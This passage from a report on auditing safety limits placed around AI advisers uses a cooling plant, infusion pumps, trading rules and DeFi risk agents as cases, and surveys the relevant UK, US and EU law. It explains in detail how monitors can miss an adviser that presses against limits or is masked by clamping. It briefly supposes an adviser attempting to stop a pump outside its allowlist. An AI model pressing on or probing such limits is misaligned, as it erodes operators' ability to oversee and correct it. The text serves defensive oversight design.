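| Proposal | Set water to 9.2 °C; adviser version 12 |
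| Result of each check | Format, allowlist, range and waiting time: pass. Step of 0.8 °C: fail. Look-ahead limit of 8.55 °C: fail |
| Limit version | 31 |
| Executed action | Water stays at 8.4 °C; layer alerts the operator |
| Override and reason | None |
| Outcome | Room at 26.7 °C at 14:15 |

An auditor can recalculate each check from the recorded inputs and limit version. Recalculating a random sample of a hundred records quickly tests the whole layer, because any mismatch means the software, the limits or the log is wrong. The record should store the actual readings rather than a link to a database that may change later. Corrections should appear as new entries beside the old ones.

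Serial numbers make missing records visible. In the neonatal unit that Melton and colleagues studied, the number of recorded infusion starts fell from 137,423 in 2014 to 85,006 in 2015 because a system update disrupted the transmission of pump data from August to December. The number then rose to 147,876.

### Measures from the record

| Measure | Calculation | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Proposals refused or altered, divided by all proposals | Has it changed, and what else changed that week? |
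| Override rate | Warnings that users overrode, divided by warnings they could override | Were the overrides right, in a sample that somebody has examined? |
| Pressure on a limit | Proposals at or beyond the limit, divided by all proposals | Would the adviser go further without the limit? |
| Repeated steps | The longest run of changes in one direction, and their total | Is the value drifting? |
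| Unused limits | Limits that refused nothing in the period | Is the limit far out on purpose, too loose or switched off? |

An adviser can repeatedly propose values at a limit without ever breaking it. A proposal exactly at the 10.0 °C limit passes the range check and doesn't raise the intervention rate, so the auditor has to count such proposals separately. The auditor also has to compare runs of repeated steps with what is normal for the time of day. Six cooling steps in a row may be normal in the morning, when the machines start running, but unusual at midnight.

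A hard limit against absurd values should rarely reject a proposal, so one that has rejected nothing for a year may be working correctly. Engineers can check by submitting a deliberately bad proposal, as they would to test a human reviewer.

An intervention rate covers only the proposals that reach the validation layer, so it would miss the 542,051 infusions that nurses ran outside the drug library in the large pump study by Souza and colleagues. Melton and colleagues note that when a nurse cancels an infusion after an alert, the log records the alert as a useful warning, even though the nurse may have restarted the same infusion without the library.

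High library use also does not imply that users heed the warnings. Souza and colleagues compared hospitals that used the library for at least 95% of infusions with hospitals that used it less. Users overrode 96.3% of warnings in one group and 96.9% in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Managers who monitored only library use in these hospitals would have learned almost nothing about whether the warnings worked.

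### Reading a log with 300 interventions

Suppose the plant's log contains 10,000 proposals, about 104 days' worth. The layer altered 300 of them, an intervention rate of 3%, and 240 of those were above the 10 °C ceiling. At least six explanations fit these totals.

| Explanation | What the full record would show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling is too low | Small excesses on many cool nights, with the room well below 27 °C | Measure whether the room and the equipment tolerate warmer water |
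| The ceiling is right and often binds | The same | Leave it alone |
| The adviser is faulty | Large excesses, or excesses unrelated to the room's temperature | Switch to the simple controller and retrain the adviser |
| A sensor reads low | Two sensors that disagree, or a cool reading while the machines draw full power | Replace the sensor and check how warm the room became |
| One problem, counted many times | Nearly identical proposals in one unbroken stretch | Count episodes instead of proposals |
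| Somebody changed the ceiling | Interventions that begin with a new limit version | Check who approved the change |

The times of the interventions are the best place to start. At four proposals an hour, one sensor stuck for the 60 hours from seven on Friday evening to seven on Monday morning could account for all 240 interventions. In a real case of such clustering, a single newborn produced 75% of an intensive care unit's alerts in one month. If the 240 are instead spread over 60 nights, a single fault is much less likely.

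The record is not enough to distinguish between the first two explanations, because the plant never ran with water above 10 °C. Distinguishing between them requires new measurements, perhaps from a supervised trial on a cool night.

The other 60 interventions might include 59 steps that were slightly too large and one attempt to stop a pump. The totals would not show that attempt, though it may be the most important entry in the log. An auditor should therefore read every refusal of an action that is not on the allowlist, and a random sample of the other interventions.

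### What auditors can require by law

Among the cases in this area, trading has the strictest rules. British rules on algorithmic trading require firms to have effective limits that prevent erroneous orders, and separately to ensure that their systems are fully tested and properly monitored. The PRA cited both duties when it fined Citigroup £33.88 million, reduced from £48.4 million for early settlement. A supervisor can therefore penalise a firm for inadequate testing as well as for a missing limit.

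American bank supervisors have moved towards looser guidance on model risk. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced guidance from 2011 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which the Federal Reserve expects to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance covers validation, monitoring and controls, but the FDIC, one of the three agencies, states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism" (Reg Report, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). KPMG (2026) explains that supervisors can still criticise a bank when weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

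The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, though not other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It therefore covers a conventional learned model that proposes credit limits but not a language-model agent that does the same job. For safety, the agent seems to need coverage more, since it has the larger action space. The agencies plan to ask for comments on AI models, so the gap may be temporary.

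Medical-device law already gives inspectors access to a maker's records. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's quality rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026, require makers to validate their designs and keep records for inspection. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to monitor their devices in use, and independent certification bodies audit the makers of all but the lowest-risk devices. But hospitals choose the limits in their pumps' drug libraries. An inspector who visits a pump's maker can check the software that enforces a limit, but may never see why a hospital set that limit at 2.2 rather than 22.

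The EU's AI Act adds duties for uses it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and safety components of products and critical infrastructure among them. The Act requires these systems to record events automatically, and both providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Authorities can demand documentation, and also source code if they cannot otherwise tell whether a system complies.

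Most of this does not apply yet. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Creditworthiness, critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the EU laws listed in Annex I | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

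Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that national authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. They will have no high-risk duties to enforce for more than a year after that. Systems on the market before those duties apply generally come under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier could therefore sell an advisory system in 2027 without having to meet the Act's logging requirements for years.

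The amendments also narrowed the duties slightly. Providers must still plan how to monitor their systems in use, but Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they no longer have to follow a Commission template. The high-risk rules no longer directly cover AI in machinery, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). The cooling plant's adviser may also fall outside the high-risk rules, since its job is to save electricity, while other components keep the room safe. Buyers who want a full audit record before 2027, or for a system the Act does not cover, should write it into the contract.

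### Auditing without seeing the adviser

Many auditors can see only the actions a system carried out. In the *Post-Mortem* discussion, LlamaRisk said it could observe every change on the blockchain, but not the agents' code, internal settings or reasons. It could therefore show that the Slope2 engine had departed from its published design, but not why.

Executed actions are enough to check whether each change respected its limits, whether repeated steps add up to a drift, and what the worst permitted values would do. But they don't show how badly the adviser is performing when the layer is correcting it most. Suppose one adviser proposes water at 10 °C all night and another, badly broken, proposes 40 °C. If the layer replaces each refused proposal with the nearest permitted value, 10 °C, the executed actions are identical. They won't reveal the broken adviser until it makes an error that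 the limits do not cover.

Access to the refused proposals is therefore both the most useful addition and the least intrusive. An auditor would notice a proposal of 40 °C at once, and the supplier would reveal none of its methods. The next step is to let the auditor submit invented inputs, such as a room at 26.9 °C with half the sensors missing, and read the resulting proposals. LlamaRisk asked for a private look at the tests that Chaos Labs ran on its agents, which goes further than this but stops short of full access. In each case, the record must identify the version of the adviser, or the auditor may examine one version while another runs the plant.

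Full access to a learned model helps an auditor less than full access to ordinary software. The auditor can read the update procedure around a neural network and might find in it an error like the mismatched timestamp. But the network itself is a large set of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules, so the auditor still has to test it from outside.

Access also matters little if the auditor has a stake in the result. LlamaRisk used to criticize Chaos Labs' updates, but now it proposes changes through the Risk Steward too. Its knowledge of the system probably improves its proposals, but a different firm should now review how much harm they could do at worst.
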